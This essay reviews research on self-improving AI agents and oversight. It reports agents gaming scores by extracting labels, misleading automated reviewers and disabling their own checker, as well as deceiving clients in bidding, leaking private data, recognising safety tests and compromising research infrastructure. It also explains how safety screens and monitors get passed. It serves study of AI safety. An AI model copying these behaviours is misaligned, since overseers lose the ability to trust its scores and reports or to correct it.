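| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The special training helped at first, but its benefit had disappeared by the fifth round. The two trained models ended slightly below the untrained one, though with 157 hard problems the difference could be due to chance.

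This experiment gave one model with fixed weights a growing record of its own results, with no competition between variants. The model probably applied a lesson from easy problems to others where it didn't fit. Hiding the rewards but keeping the rest of the record would show whether the rewards mattered or the model was only repeating its earlier choices. The habit it lost was a matter of good working practice, so the result is only indirect evidence about honesty or caution.

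In the first group test, eight agents repeatedly decided whether to take part in what Han and colleagues call collusion. If enough joined, everyone's money grew by 20%. Otherwise, those who joined lost 20%. When success required four agents, 76.8% of the untrained agents colluded at first, compared with 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. Collusion then increased over three rounds, even among the trained agents. When success required six or eight agents, early failures often reduced collusion to nearly zero.

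In Han and colleagues' example of "collusion", the agents choose whether to invest in a shared pool, and success makes all of them richer. The word makes their behavior sound worse than it was, because they abandoned a preference from training but didn't clearly harm anyone.

The spread of collusion resembles selection, because the agents took up a strategy after seeing it succeed. It could also be conformity, since each agent could see what the others had chosen. Showing agents each other's choices but not the results would help distinguish the two explanations.

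Alignment training held up much better in a second group test, where agents negotiated over a number such as a noise limit. Some were assigned to raise it and others to lower it, and failing to push in the assigned direction counted as a violation. Over six rounds, violations became more common among untrained Qwen agents and GPT-4.1-mini agents but stayed low among Qwen agents that had learned their roles through DPO.

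### Useful rules in the wrong place

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether changes that make an agent more capable can later make it unsafe. The agent was a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and health records. In each of 48 sequences of tasks, it first did ordinary work and could revise its standing instructions, its memory or its tools. The researchers then stopped it from changing and gave it new tasks that required it to respect privacy, seek permission or avoid making things up. A copy that had never changed itself did the same tasks.

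The agents that had changed themselves completed 47.2% of the new tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged copies. But they behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests (43.9%), while the copies never did.

This contrast is so sharp because the researchers searched for tests that would show it. An automatic process rewrote each test up to five times to find a version that the changed agent would fail and its copy would pass. Across all the versions tried, the changed agents failed 32.2% of the time and the copies 24.3%. That gap of about 8 points is a fairer estimate of the effect, though the search influenced these tests too.

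The search also favoured tasks that led the agent to make a change relevant to the later safety test, so in a sense the researchers were selecting for unsafe agents. Their results show that useful changes can cause later harm, but not how often this would happen in normal use.

In one case, an agent wrote itself a rule to include full insurance numbers whenever it handled benefits paperwork. It later included them in a message to a friend about being late for dinner. The user had asked for those numbers, so the rule may not have been the only cause. Removing the rule and repeating the test would show whether the rule contributed. Das and colleagues say their comparison can't attribute a failure to a particular change, and they leave that test for future work.

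Tools were the riskiest part to change, with failures in 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for standing instructions and 37.1% for memory. Failure rates also differed between models, with GPT 5.6 Luna failing 30.0% of the tests and Kimi K2.5 failing 60.8%.

The team also built a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before the agent responds. With Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory, but only 54.8% of those that followed changes to tools. An agent's reasoning can look harmless when the problem is in the code of a tool it uses.

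### Does deception win?

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes deception as an "evolutionarily stable strategy" for competing agents. In each of its 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a contract whose terms neither can fully meet. For example, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000, but one bidder needs 21 days and the other needs at least $6,500.

GPT-4o plays the client and sees only what the bidders say. Another copy of GPT-4o knows the truth and counts false claims. After a bidding session, an agent reflects on the result and rewrites its strategy once. Some agents had permission to deceive, while the instructions for others didn't mention deception. The averages over six models were:

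| | Deception allowed: before | After | Deception not mentioned: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 6.7% | 40.7% | 5.7% | 36.7% |
| Sessions with a false claim | 93.7% | 95.3% | 88.3% | 93.7% |
| Turns with a false claim | 66.7% | 76.3% | 48.3% | 63.3% |
| False claims per session | 3.6 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Every model made false claims in at least 84% of sessions from the start, so deception did not emerge during the experiment. It became somewhat more common after the update. Since wins increased about sixfold while the number of false claims barely rose, the agents may mainly have become more persuasive.

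The starting figures also have problems. If the client always chose one of the two bidders, bidders would win half the contracts on average, but no model won more than 12% at first, so the client apparently rejected both most of the time. The starting figures match those from a separate test in which each bidder spoke only once. With one turn per session, the share of turns containing a false claim should equal the share of sessions containing one, but the two shares differ widely in the table. If the later sessions gave bidders more turns, that change could explain some of the increase in wins.

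The setup also favoured deception, because the client was instructed to consider whether each bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements but had no way to check those promises. Human judges agreed with 96% of the client's choices, but they relied on the same statements. Nobody found out later that a promise was false, so bidders were not penalised for lying.

Ying and colleagues also compared three kinds of guidance, using three models and 10 scenarios. Agents could reflect freely, were advised to be honest, or were encouraged to deceive. With the honesty advice, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract and made false claims in about 40% of its turns, half the rate without guidance. But Gemini and Kimi K2 made more false claims in total, 5.3 to 5.4 per session compared with about 3.7. The advice seems to have concentrated the false claims in fewer turns, so we can't judge from these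 agents how well honesty performs.

Deceptive strategies transferred better to new situations in at least one case. When agents applied a strategy from one scenario to nine others, Qwen won all of its bids after being encouraged to deceive and 67% after being advised to be honest.

None of this tests whether deception is evolutionarily stable. In game theory, a strategy is stable if a few newcomers with a different strategy can't spread through a population that uses it. Let W(a, b) be how often a bidder using strategy a beats one using b. Deception (D) is stable against honesty (H) if either of these holds:

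- W(D, D) > W(H, D)
- W(D, D) = W(H, D), and W(D, H) > W(H, H)

If the client always picks a winner, two equally deceptive bidders each win half the time on average. The first condition therefore requires an honest newcomer to win fewer than half of the contracts it bids on against deceivers. The experiment could not measure this because it had no reliably honest bidders. It also had no population in which winners left more copies than losers.

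Selection can't explain the single update either, because the agent adopted its new strategy without first checking that it beat the old one. The agent probably responded to the result and the client's feedback, and it may have imitated its opponent. Giving some agents random results would show whether losing pushes them towards deception. Researchers could test whether deception is stable by letting a population of deceptive agents compete for many rounds, copying the winners and adding a few honest bidders. The result might well change if clients could check claims or remember who had lied to them.

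## Can selection criteria be designed to favour wanted traits?

Selection criteria can favour a wanted trait, but only as reliably as someone can measure it. Whoever runs a loop chooses which tests count, how to combine scores, which failures disqualify a variant, which past variants to keep, and when a person checks the results. These choices matter because later repairs are often incomplete. In the misevolution experiments, for example, extra safety training did not fully restore what the agents had lost.

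### Weighted sums and minimum requirements

The simplest way to select for safety is to add it to the fitness score. Suppose a loop compares coding agents on how many bugs they fix and how often they ask before deleting files. One rule could weight bug fixing at 0.7 and asking at 0.3. Another could reject any agent that asks less than 90% of the time, then pick the remaining agent that fixes the most bugs.

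| Agent | Bugs fixed | Asks before deleting | Weighted sum | Meets the 90% minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 80% | 60% | 74.0 | No |
| L | 65% | 92% | 73.1 | Yes |
| M | 50% | 99% | 64.7 | Yes |

The weighted sum selects K, while the minimum requirement selects L. K's 15-point lead in bug fixing adds 10.5 points to its weighted sum, slightly more than the 9.6 it loses by asking less often. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would put L first, but a two-point gain in bug fixing would still offset a three-point drop in caution, so caution could keep falling as long as bug fixing kept improving.

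A minimum requirement rules out that trade, but it favours caution only up to the minimum. M gets no extra credit for asking 99% of the time, so later generations can become less cautious until they barely pass.

A loop could also keep every agent that no other agent beats on both measures. That rule would keep K, L and M, which preserves caution but postpones the decision about which agent to use. With many measures, the rule removes almost no agents, because one agent rarely beats another on all of them.

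### A hidden score for a research agent

Scoring variants on hidden tests favours improvements that carry over to new cases. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes AIDE², a system that Weco AI built around this idea. It evolves the scaffold of a research agent through two nested loops. In the inner loop, the agent works on tasks such as training a machine-learning model or solving a programming-contest problem, and it receives a public score for each attempt. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the first one's code. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if the new agent's solutions score higher on private data. Every version has the same budget for each task, so a rewrite can't win just by using more resources.

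In an eight-day run, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites. Hiding the private score affected selection, since about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a private score across the three runs had beaten the current best on the public score.

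The final agent also did better than the starting agent on four outside benchmarks. It beat the human-built agent by a wide margin on programming contests, 1,790 points to 1,511. On machine-learning research tasks, it led by only 0.3 percentage points, well within the margin of error.

A hidden score can still become less useful over time. The outer agent reads all the earlier private scores before proposing a rewrite, so a long run could fit the hidden data without any agent seeing that data. The outside benchmarks suggest that this was not a serious problem in AIDE². A rewrite can also win by luck, and later rewrites then build on it.

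### Why did reward hacking fall?

AIDE² never selected against reward hacking, but the rate fell anyway. Weco measured it on Kernel-Bench, the graphics-processor tasks from its earlier study, which the loop had not used. It counted a routine as reward hacking if it ran more than 2% faster on its own, but lost over half of that speed-up or crashed when used to train a whole model.

According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a software company's blog post, the rate had fallen from 63% for the starting agent to 34% for the final one when Weco announced AIDE² in July 2026. Across 38 cases, Weco's September paper gives 55% (21 cases) for the starting agent, 32% (12) for the final one and 39% (15) for the human-built agent.

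Noqta attributes the fall entirely to the hidden score, which makes overfitting to the public score a losing strategy. That is plausible, but Weco did not identify which rewrites lowered the rate, and other causes are possible.

The final agent's prompts tell the model that a hidden test will determine its score and that it should prefer solutions that generalise. This instruction might reduce reward hacking in any agent, evolved or not. The agent also has a rule that penalises suspiciously high scores, but when Weco replayed the rule on the outside benchmark runs, it never changed which solution the agent chose, so it can't explain any reduction in reward hacking on those runs.

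The rate of speed-ups that disappear in real training could also depend on the agent's ability. An agent that writes better routines will have fewer of them, but so will an agent that finds fewer speed-ups of any kind. A lower rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has improved.

Two experiments could help separate these causes. Removing the instruction from the final agent would show how much the wording contributes. Repeating the whole run with the public score as the fitness score would show whether hiding the score matters. If reward hacking fell just as much in that run, the hidden score was probably not the cause.

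One of the evolved changes affected the scoring itself. For one task, the scoring script crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the final agent includes a patch that prevents this. The repair was legitimate, but the selection rule would have treated a dishonest patch the same way if it had raised the private score as much.

### Searching without a score

Agents can't game a score if their loop doesn't have one. In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), coding agents edited their own code for ten generations without trying any benchmark tasks. In each generation, an agent read records of earlier self-edits, including the reasoning, the code changes and anything that went wrong. It then edited a copy of itself and checked that the changes worked. The edited copy always became the next agent.

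Two lines of agents run side by side and share their records. One has a written instruction to build tools for things it finds difficult, and the other has an instruction to get better at changing its approach when something fails.

The team tested the final agents with two model families on three benchmarks. The average score of the two lines rose in all six combinations, by about 1 to 7 percentage points. With DeepSeek models, the search cost $4.03. Two searches that tested each new version cost $7.90 and $8.59 and produced agents of similar quality.

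SelfSearch accepts every new version, so it involves almost no selection between variants. Most of the selection happens when the model chooses which problems to work on and which edits to keep. People narrowed those choices by writing the two instructions.

Individual ideas can still spread. With GPT models, a tool for replacing an exact piece of text appeared in one line in the first generation and in the other line in the second. A routine for revising failed plans appeared in the opposite order. Each line probably copied the other's idea from its records, without a score showing that the idea was useful.

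The records seem to help, but the evidence is weak. When Yang and colleagues withheld them, the DeepSeek agents averaged 83.8% on one benchmark, compared with 86.7% for the full system and 81.7% for the starting agent. With only 120 tasks, these differences could be due to chance.

Removing the score removes the reward for gaming it, but traits can still drift. Neither instruction asks for honesty or caution, so both traits depend on the model's existing habits. A designer could add an instruction about caution, but would need a test to see whether it worked. Selection on a score also returns when someone benchmarks the finished agents and uses the better one.

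### A score for weak-to-strong training

The score itself can also measure progress on alignment. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe a team of AI agents at Anthropic that worked on training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This is a stand-in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was:

performance gap recovered = (result − weak model's result) / (result with correct labels − weak model's result)

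Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap between them.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days by sharing findings and code and building on each other's work. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000. One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.93, included an evolution strategy. Its fitness score rewarded a model for giving the same confident answer when two options swapped places.

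The best method also worked on new maths and coding data. However, another top method made no clear difference when the team tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems.

The agents also raised their scores in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- **Common answers:** On maths questions, the most frequent answer was often correct, so agents could label answers without using either model's judgment.
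- **Recognising the writer:** Agents grouped computer programs by which model had written them and found that some groups were right more often.
- **Running the code:** Agents tested the programs directly, which bypassed both the weak model and the strong one.
- **Extracting labels:** An agent could change one prediction, resubmit, and see whether the score rose. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about.
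- **Keeping lucky runs:** In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies with different random seeds, kept the best, and used it to train the next generation.

Limiting submissions stopped these tricks only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the tricks returned. Test data from a different source didn't catch the shortcuts in maths and coding, because the same shortcuts worked on that data too.

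### Repairing alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) added more safeguards. In it, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods to reduce ten problems in small models, including deception, hallucination and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). Alignment is the score and capability is the minimum requirement, which reverses the earlier example with K, L and M.

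For each problem, the score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean. With two benchmarks, a method that closes 40% of the gap on each scores 40%, while one that closes 80% on one and none on the other scores zero, even though its ordinary average is also 40%. The geometric mean therefore favours broad improvement, which seems to matter because methods developed on a single benchmark did not generalise.

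The capability requirement is looser. A method fails it only if the trained model's margin of error falls entirely below the original model's. On a 400-question test where the original scores 70%, the trained model could score about nine points lower and still pass.

For all ten problems, the top-scoring method improved results on a benchmark the agents never saw. Chosen methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better in nearly every comparison using Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour.

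The best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems the researchers addressed. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it probably included some luck.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data designed to imitate a benchmark, and eight involved misleading the automated reviewer; some attempts fit more than one category. Only one of the 39, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its problem. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, but it may have missed cheating that the agents never wrote about.

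In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The loop rejected any data that significantly worsened one of the ten problems, made the model more likely to recognise tests, or made it refuse more harmless requests. After about 60 hours and over 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Petri was also the fitness score in this test, so it no longer provided an independent check.

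Anthropic acknowledges that it did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a model selected for alignment at one stage of training may still lose it at the next.

### Keeping variety and reviewing changes

An archive can preserve traits that the current score undervalues. But, as with the cautious prompt in the MAP-Elites grid, it reliably preserves caution only if caution is one of the criteria for keeping a variant. It can also preserve variants that cheat.

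A search can lose variety if nobody maintains it. In the weak-to-strong study, agents that chose their own directions soon converged on a few, such as having a model train on its own labels. When Wen and colleagues assigned each agent a different broad direction, they kept exploring more widely, improved faster and reached a higher score.

Chen and colleagues did not find this benefit. In their study, scores kept rising while the variety of ideas fell slightly, and giving five agents different ideas from human researchers didn't help. This may be because the agents received specific proposals. Wen and colleagues had found that specific ideas written in advance worked much worse than broad directions.

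Human review can favour traits that no benchmark measures, such as restraint or clear code. Researchers read the record of code changes and caught the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that had disabled its own checker. But people can't read everything, and some evolved code is hard to understand. Weco doesn't know which parts of its final agent improve performance and which are unused leftovers from earlier rewrites.

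To make review easier, Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor rejected the method if the code didn't match the description. Automated review costs less than human review, but asking a model to check its own search for cheating had mixed results in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*. Any reviewer who decides which variants survive also selects for whatever persuades that reviewer, as the eight attempts to mislead the automated reviewer suggest.

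### Getting past the screen

Repeated search against the same screen favours whatever the screen misses. Suppose a loop accepts agents that ask before deleting files in at least 18 of 20 tests. An agent that asks only 80% of the time has a 21% chance of passing. If the loop screens ten such agents, there is a 90% chance that at least one passes.

With 200 tests and the same 90% minimum, these lucky passes would almost disappear. More tests of the same kind would not help against an agent that is cautious only in the situations they cover. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found that, with enough attempts, an AI system can produce training data that passes a safety screen but still makes another model misaligned.

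Developers can reduce this problem by keeping one test out of the loop until the end. In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues did this with Petri, which played no part in choosing the methods.

Even an unused test may not work if the model recognises it as a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. Suspecting a test doesn't mean that a model behaves differently. But if a model is safe only when it suspects a test, a safety requirement can't distinguish it from a model that is always safe.

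Selection could even favour an agent that asks for permission only during safety tests. If asking slows it down, the agent can meet the safety minimum and still save time on the capability tests by not asking there. The Avida organisms that stopped copying themselves during a test evolved much the same strategy without any understanding.

A loop can reject variants that recognise tests more often, as Chen and colleagues' loop did, but only if the recognition is visible in what the model writes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that help monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they expected.

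In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (2026), the safety lab Apollo Research reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, without prompting, how its actions during training would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. Selection can't remove a goal that no longer affects a model's score, however strict the criteria are.

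## Could these loops accelerate beyond human oversight?

People can correct a bad selection rule only while they can still check what the loop produces. They could lose that ability if each generation of AI built a better successor, and did so faster than the generation before. Discussions of this possibility often mix three claims:

- **AI speeds up AI research.** People make faster progress with AI than they would without it.
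- **A loop keeps improving a system.** Later versions perform better than earlier ones.
- **Each improvement makes the next one easier.** The system gets better at improving itself, by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new improvements.

There is good evidence for the first two. Runaway growth would need the third.

### A simple growth model

Suppose the first round of a loop raises a system's ability by 10 points on an open-ended scale, and each later round gains r times as much as the round before:

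total gain after n rounds = 10 × (1 + r + r² + … + rⁿ⁻¹)

| Rounds | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
| 10 | 45 | 100 | 260 |
| 20 | 49 | 200 | 1,867 |

Suppose the first round of improvement gains 10 points and each later round gains r times as much as the one before. If r is 0.8, the total gain keeps growing but never reaches 50 points, while if r is 1.2, it grows without limit. After three rounds the two totals differ by only 12 points, so a short experiment with a noisy test may not show which case applies.

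The value of r depends on both the system and the problem. If an improvement makes a system 20% better at research but leaves the next improvement 50% harder to find, r is 1.2 ÷ 1.5, or 0.8. A system can therefore get better at improving itself while its progress slows. The scale used to measure progress matters too, because gains on a benchmark have to shrink as scores approach 100%.

The model describes growth per round, so growth over time depends on how long each round takes. If r is 1.2 and every round takes a year, growth is exponential. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes 80% as long as the last, infinitely many rounds fit into five years, and the model predicts unlimited ability by then. In an intermediate case, where the rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, growth is faster than exponential, but ability stays finite at every date.

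*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, concludes that growth towards infinity is harder than recent economic models imply, because the time per round must fall rapidly towards zero. This condition is hard to meet because training runs and experiments take time.

### How much faster is AI research?

AI companies have published evidence that AI speeds up their own work, though the size of the effect is uncertain. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was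 that AI had raised their output about fourfold, but the company expects the true figure was lower.

Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks the new model to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

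Choosing what to do next is harder. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and prompted models to suggest what to do instead. A judge model with access to each session's outcome preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

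OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. However, someone had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output.

OpenAI published a follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the follow-up found that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models.

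These figures support the first claim. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems, but more code and agent time don't show that each improvement makes the next one easier. AlphaEvolve is a more direct example of AI improving the process that produces AI, though its edits cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

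Anthropic also points out that the slowest steps limit the whole process, a principle that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI makes 80% of research ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole goes only 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time, research would go only five times faster.

### Agents that build agents

The transfer tests in Hyperagents gave some evidence for the third claim, since the evolved improvers were much better than the original at improving performance on a new task. Newer benchmarks test whether agents have the skills that a compounding loop would need.

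Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, asked coding agents to build other agents. Each coding agent had 12 or 24 hours to write an agent for one kind of task, such as competition maths or software repair, and could test drafts on a practice set. Lu and colleagues then scored the finished agent on a held-out test. For each kind of task, all the finished agents had to use the same small model, so only differences in the scaffold could affect their scores.

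Only 5 of the 39 combinations of model and task beat the human baseline when scores were averaged over three runs. Three of the five were in maths and programming contests, where the baseline seems to have been a minimal agent with a standard prompt. Results also varied between runs. The agents that Claude Opus 4.6 built for software repair solved 60%, 51% and 22% of the tasks. A loop could cope with this variation by keeping the best agent, as long as its test could identify which agent was best.

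These models are no longer current, and newer ones would probably do better. Agents built by Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 39.3% on tasks in a computer terminal, compared with 26.2% for those built by its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

An automatic auditor flagged five runs for attempted cheating. In one, GPT-5.3-Codex tried to extract the correct answers. None of these attempts raised a final score, because the answers were on a separate, isolated system. When Lu and colleagues directly asked agents to find weaknesses in the scoring system, the agents nearly always refused. But when the researchers withheld the access key that the finished agent needed to call its model, agents broke the rules in seven of eight trials. A loop that requires higher scores after honest improvements run out could create similar pressure.

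### Agents that improve training

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper suggests that agents could also improve how models learn. A better training algorithm would benefit every later model, including the one that runs the next agent.

In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten research projects, each with a working training algorithm. An agent had four hours on one graphics processor to improve the algorithm, guided by a quick approximate test. The researchers then ran the new code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with an evaluator the agent could not use.

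On their scale, the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1.0. The average over 290 attempts was 0.166, and the best of six systems, which used Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the result was worse than the original, though a loop could discard these failures. The scores look low partly because a perfect result can mean solving every problem on a test, which may be impossible for the small models involved.

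Most agents avoided the hardest part of the task. Of the 263 attempts that changed anything, 141 adjusted settings such as the length of training, and these scored 0.126 on average. The other 122 changed how the model learns and averaged 0.226. Between the lowest and highest settings for reasoning effort, the share of attempts that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Longer reasoning might also have raised scores in other ways.

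AI4AI-Bench covers a single round of improvement. To test the third claim, someone would have to train a new agent with the improved algorithm and see whether that agent designed an even better one.

### Do the gains carry over?

In a compounding loop, each generation has to solve problems that earlier generations never faced. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, published in November, tested how far gains carry over. Three self-improving systems, including Hyperagents, practised six games while their language models stayed fixed. The table counts how each of the 18 pairings of system and game did after practice:

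| Test | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the same levels | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| New levels, same difficulty | 16 | 0 | 2 |
| Harder levels | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| A different game that needs the same main ability | 9 | 2 | 7 |

Most systems learned something they could use on new levels, but practicing one game was nearly as likely to hurt as to help in another. Hyperagents also improved in five of eight tests on games that needed a different ability. Two of the games had only five test tasks each, so some of these results may be due to chance.

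### What the surveys find

Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in the survey by Chen and colleagues describe bounded loops, in which a fixed outside evaluator determines what counts as better. Tan and colleagues found that the part of a system that makes the improvements is almost always fixed too. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing new ones, but that existing studies do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement.

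According to Chen and colleagues, A-Evolve-Training is the closest published system to a fully automatic loop. For several weeks it ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model, proposing changes, launching runs and deciding what to keep without human help. It finished eighth out of about 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 compared with 0.87 for the top human entry.

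During the run, A-Evolve-Training's internal score reached record highs while its results on the outside test did not improve. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign. People had set its objective and the range of changes it could try. But if loops could reliably detect when their scores had stopped being useful, they would need less human involvement.

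Published research may also lag behind private work. Chen and colleagues warn that the most advanced loops are inside the leading laboratories, and that outsiders see only what those laboratories choose to publish.

### What might limit the pace

Chen and colleagues put the most emphasis on evaluation as a limit, because no program can reliably check whether a research question is worth asking. They suggest watching for AI that can reliably judge research directions, which would remove one of the main reasons people are still involved.

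Experiments may also need more computing power than is available. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Whitfill and Wu, who used data from four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to ask whether extra research labour can make up for limited compute. In one version of their model it can, so AI researchers could speed up progress with existing computers. In another version, which accounts for the growing size of leading experiments, limited compute holds back progress however many AI researchers there are. The data don't yet show which version is right.

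In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to avoid slowing down. But Naam also says the data are poor and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

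*Lossy self-improvement* makes the related prediction that progress will look more linear than exponential. The essay also predicts that AI will become central to its own development, but with more waste and repetition as companies add more agents and compute.

Anthropic sees signs of acceleration. It reports that the length of software tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Its own examples don't clearly show this. Its models could complete tasks of four minutes in March 2024, about an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that, so the length rose 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Three models from one company are too few to establish whether progress is accelerating. A faster trend could also come from more compute, which OpenAI says has grown significantly since 2025.

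### How developers judge the risk

Oversight could fail without runaway growth, even if each change to a system brings a smaller gain than the last. Suppose a company's agents propose 100 code changes a week, its staff can review at most 100, and the number of proposals grows by 20% a month. After a year, the staff can review only about 11% of the proposals.

Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck in its work. It now has Claude check every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Automated review helps people keep up, but it makes them depend on one AI system to check another.

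Anthropic considers three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people set the direction, or AI designs its own successors. It thinks current evidence points to the second. It worries that in the third, the rare cases of misalignment in today's models could become more common and harder to understand as each model builds the next. It also says that well-aligned models might find better solutions to misalignment than people have, or stop development if they could not.

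OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. In July 2026, it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The pause shows that a company can interrupt a loop, though OpenAI did so only after the compromise had happened.

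Sakana AI, which helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, opened a laboratory for recursive self-improvement in Tokyo in 2026. It reports that its loops have produced changes that passed benchmarks but failed in real use, and agents that found ways around their constraints. It treats these failures as the central engineering problem. The laboratory also aims to make self-improvement work with modest compute. If it succeeds, many more organisations could run such loops, and limits on large computing clusters would do less to control them.

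Self-improvement also makes attacks harder to undo. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 combinations of an agent's parts and the stages of its self-improvement, and judged that 17 face critical threats with no effective defence. Restarting an ordinary agent removes a malicious instruction, but a self-improving agent may have saved it in its memory, tools or weights. An agent that can change any part of itself can also change its own safety checks. The threat ratings are the reviewers' own judgements and mostly concern deliberate attacks, so they are weak evidence of how fast loops might accelerate. They do support keeping safety checks where the agent can't edit them, as *Hyperagents* did with its scoring code.

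### Proposals for slowing or tracking the loop

OpenAI wants the law to require AI developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. According to *The Gentle Singularity; the Fast Takeoff*, OpenAI has tracked self-improvement as a risk under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, since April 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Many safety experts fear that alignment research won't keep up with faster progress in other abilities, though others hope that automated research could produce a breakthrough in alignment.

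Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a pause, and says it expects it would join one if other leading developers also stopped and outsiders could verify it. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that the company planned to discuss the issue with lawmakers. Companies in several countries would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. A pause would also be hard to verify, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic notes that the systems for verifying arms treaties took decades to build.

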